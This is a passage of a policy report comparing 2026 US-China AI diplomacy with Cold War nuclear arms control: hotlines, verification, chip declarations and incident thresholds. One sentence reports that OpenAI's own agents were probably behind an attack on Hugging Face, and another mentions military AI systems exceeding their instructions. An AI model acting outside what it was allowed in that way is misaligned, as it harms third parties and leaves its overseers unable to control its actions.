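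Governments might also have very little time to respond. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in an AI system could happen within hours or even seconds, though others may take months. A treaty might therefore have to set out some responses in advance, such as an immediate halt to training while inspectors investigate. Stopping chip deliveries, as Belfield proposes, would be quicker than waiting for the Security Council, but a country could keep using the chips it already had.

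The Security Council could do almost nothing to punish the United States or China, because each could veto any penalty against itself. In treaties between the superpowers, the main penalty for cheating was that the other side would stop complying too. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, failed to bring it back into compliance, and left the treaty in 2019. Under an AI treaty that worked the same way, the United States and China would each resist deep cuts to their chip stocks, because each would want enough chips to catch up quickly if the other cheated.

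## Moving from crisis hotlines to inspections: the order of steps

The United States and the Soviet Union began in 1963 with a cable for emergency messages rather than deep arms cuts. Another 25 years passed before either let the other's inspectors into its missile bases. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing announced a similar emergency channel for AI.

### How the superpowers reached inspections

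During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed a hotline agreement the following June, and the line was working ten weeks later. It carried typed text, which is harder to misunderstand than speech. The line was first used in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading toward the ship were only going to investigate.

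In August 1963 the two superpowers and Britain also signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The Americans wanted at least seven, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Each side could check the narrower ban from outside the other's territory, for example by sampling the air for fallout. But both superpowers went on to test more bombs underground than they had tested above ground.

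The hotline agreement didn't say which events a government had to report. Eight years later, in 1971, each side promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

The first limits on missiles followed in May 1972, after two and a half years of talks. American satellites had been photographing Soviet bases since 1960. The photographs showed missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so the agreement limited launchers. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Both then fitted more warheads to each missile, which the agreement allowed. The agreement also banned converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, but the negotiators had not agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Americans therefore had no legal ground for complaint when the Soviet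 Union replaced some of its light missiles with much bigger ones.

The INF Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Many of these were on trucks, which satellites can easily lose track of. The two countries therefore exchanged lists of their missiles and locations, and inspectors began checking the lists in July 1988. At first, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

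| Step | How each side checked the other | What it took from earlier steps | Time since the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and partial test ban, 1963 | Air samples, seismographs and satellites, for the test ban | Five years of test-ban talks | 14 years after the first Soviet bomb |
| First missile limits, 1972 | Satellites | Experience of a ban that each side could check from outside | 9 years |
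| INF Treaty, 1987 | Satellites, exchanged lists and inspectors | Agreed rules on satellites, and 15 years of arguing over compliance | 15 years |

One step did not automatically lead to the next. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, accepted inspectors, whom his predecessors had regarded as spies, but no earlier agreement had guaranteed that he would. Much of the 24 years between the hotline and the INF Treaty was also spent waiting for leaders who wanted a deal. The missile talks of 1969–72 and the INF talks, which started in 1981, took about eight and a half of those years, including a break of more than a year in the INF talks.

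### What remains of nuclear arms control

Most of the later steps did not last. New START, a 2010 treaty, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The treaty, the last nuclear arms treaty between the two countries, expired in February 2026, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The 1972 treaty on missile defence and the INF Treaty had already ended. The hotline and the partial test ban survive, perhaps because governments give up so little by keeping them.

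On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen for the first leader-level talks on nuclear arms control since New START lapsed. They promised further dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits. "We need more than diplomatic theatre and photo opportunities," Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges*. President Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers, which would return them to roughly the stage arms control had reached in 1963.

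China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have over 5,000 each. As Kang notes, China wants the other two to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limit. It could make the same demand about AI chips, since the United States has about five times as much computing power as China does.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give anything up, since neither had announced plans to let a computer decide.

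The September 2026 agreement came at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Beijing's version has an "AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the two texts appear to cover the same systems. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but it kept its own. The two governments can hold talks under different names, but a treaty would need one definition of the systems it covers.

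Neither the talks nor the channel limits what either country may build. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that they aren't arms control because they have no enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. AI diplomacy is therefore at the stage nuclear diplomacy had reached when the hotline was set up, but without an equivalent of the test ban that came with it.

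It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, held a first conversation on AI in New York in September as part of their trade talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the next round for the 27th. But early in December The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, said the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear. Bessent and He didn't appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the Shenzhen summit. By then, about as much time had passed since the channel was agreed as engineers had needed to get the 1963 hotline running.

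Trump and Xi themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump said both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails but hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's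 *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

### What an incident channel needs

A hotline is only useful if the government using it knows what has happened. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and they would need technical staff to run the channel. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the US government would have had nothing useful to tell the Chinese government during that week.

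The governments haven't made public which incidents count. Suggestions range from an AI agent breaking into foreign websites, which Triolo thinks is a likely trigger, to accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce many alerts about minor break-ins, while a high one would miss early warnings. The governments also haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

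A hotline also helps only if someone answers it. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. The two militaries do talk in calmer times. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026) reports that their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Regular test messages would show that the line works, but not that anyone would answer it in a crisis.

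The AI talks are also vulnerable because they began as part of trade negotiations. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks too.

### Sisson and Jiang's proposals for military AI

The most detailed ideas for the next step come from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. They published their proposals shortly before the September summit, and The Straits Times summarised them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The proposals concern military AI and nuclear command systems, not the counting of chips by inspectors that the headline could suggest, and they include no plan to ration chips or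 limit training.

Sisson and Jiang both start from the danger that one country's AI system interferes with the other's nuclear command network. The system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or been taken over by a hacker, but the country under attack could have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and wants energy, finance and healthcare protected.

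He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake this for an attack. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, much as Johnson explained his aircraft in 1967. The other country would have to believe the message, though, and a government that had ordered an attack could send the same one.

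Jiang's request for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" is probably the most useful for later agreements. Without a shared definition, one army could require an officer to approve each attack, another could let an officer approve a whole campaign in advance, and both could claim to be complying. Even with a definition, the red lines would be difficult to check, because satellites can be used to count silos but not to tell whether a person or a program launched a cyberattack. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, which could make an accidental war less likely without bringing inspections much closer.

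### Doubts in Washington, Beijing and Moscow

Trump opposes what he calls "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and has warned that broad restraints could help China. His accord with American AI companies is voluntary. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries will allow. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both reluctant to accept limits. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

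China says it wants weapons to stay under human control, but also that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers. It sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. This makes it hard to propose chip limits to China as a safety measure while export controls already restrict its chips for another purpose. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Restricting those systems could be a starting point, because American companies also say they fear them.

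Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers an IAEA for AI unlikely. He told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that a comprehensive ban is practically impossible to verify because leading work is secret, AI has a huge number of users, and the technology spreads quickly into other systems. He is right about a ban on AI in general, but negotiators in 1963 faced the same difficulty with underground nuclear tests and agreed to ban only the tests they could check. The equivalent today would be an agreement covering only very large data centres.

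### The United Nations as a source of shared evidence

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Xi has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI, but Trump's position rules that out for now.

The UN's scientific panel on AI may achieve more, although it has no right to inspect anyone. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Scientists helped prepare the nuclear test ban in a similar way. In the summer of 1958, experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva and agreed on how a network of monitoring posts could detect nuclear tests. Negotiations on a ban began that October. New data soon showed that small underground tests were harder to detect than the experts had thought, which is partly why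 the ban left them out. If the AI panel agreed on how to measure training compute, and admitted what it couldn't measure, it would give negotiators a comparable start.

### Whether AI leaves enough time

A missile silo counted by satellite in 1972 was still a silo in 1987, so the earlier limits remained meaningful despite slow negotiations. AI changes much faster. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months from 2024, which is roughly an eightfold increase each year.

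Nine years passed between the hotline and the first missile limits, which would be a very long time to wait for a limit on chips. At the threefold-a-year rate used earlier, the model that needed 160,000 chips would by then need only eight, which fit in a single server. At the slower rate of 1.7-fold a year, it would need about 1,350. Neither trend is certain to last nine years, but both suggest that AI negotiators can't finish each stage before starting the next.

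Governments could run several stages at once, because some of the nuclear steps were quick once they were allowed. In May 1986 a private American environmental group signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and about six weeks later its seismometers were recording near the main Soviet test site. In August and September 1988 the American and Soviet governments each measured the force of one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Chinese and American scientists could similarly try out inspection methods on an old cluster of chips with no secrets on it before their governments agree on any limit.

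### Signs of movement to the next stage

| Sign | What would count | Nuclear counterpart | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working channel | Named offices at each end, and regular test messages | Hotline, 1963 | Announced, status unclear |
| A list of reportable incidents | A published threshold, and companies with a duty to report | Accidents agreement, 1971 | No public list |
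| A shared definition of a covered system | A number of chips or an amount of training compute | Launchers in 1972, missile ranges in 1987 | No sign of one |
| Exchanged declarations | Lists of large data centres and the chips in them | Missile lists under the INF Treaty | No sign of any |
| A trial inspection | Each side counting chips at one of the other's sites | Seismic trials, 1986 and 1988 | No sign of one |

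The two sides have to agree on a definition before they make their declarations, or their lists will cover different things. The definition also has to be something an inspector can measure. "Dangerous AI" would repeat the mistake over heavy missiles. With "any site with more than 10,000 advanced chips", each side would know what to list, provided they also agreed on which chips are advanced. A trial inspection of a site that size would be a modest job, since about 300 random checks would probably reveal if 1% of the chips were missing.

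Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the two governments to start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A published list of reportable incidents would be a more useful result than another statement about human control.
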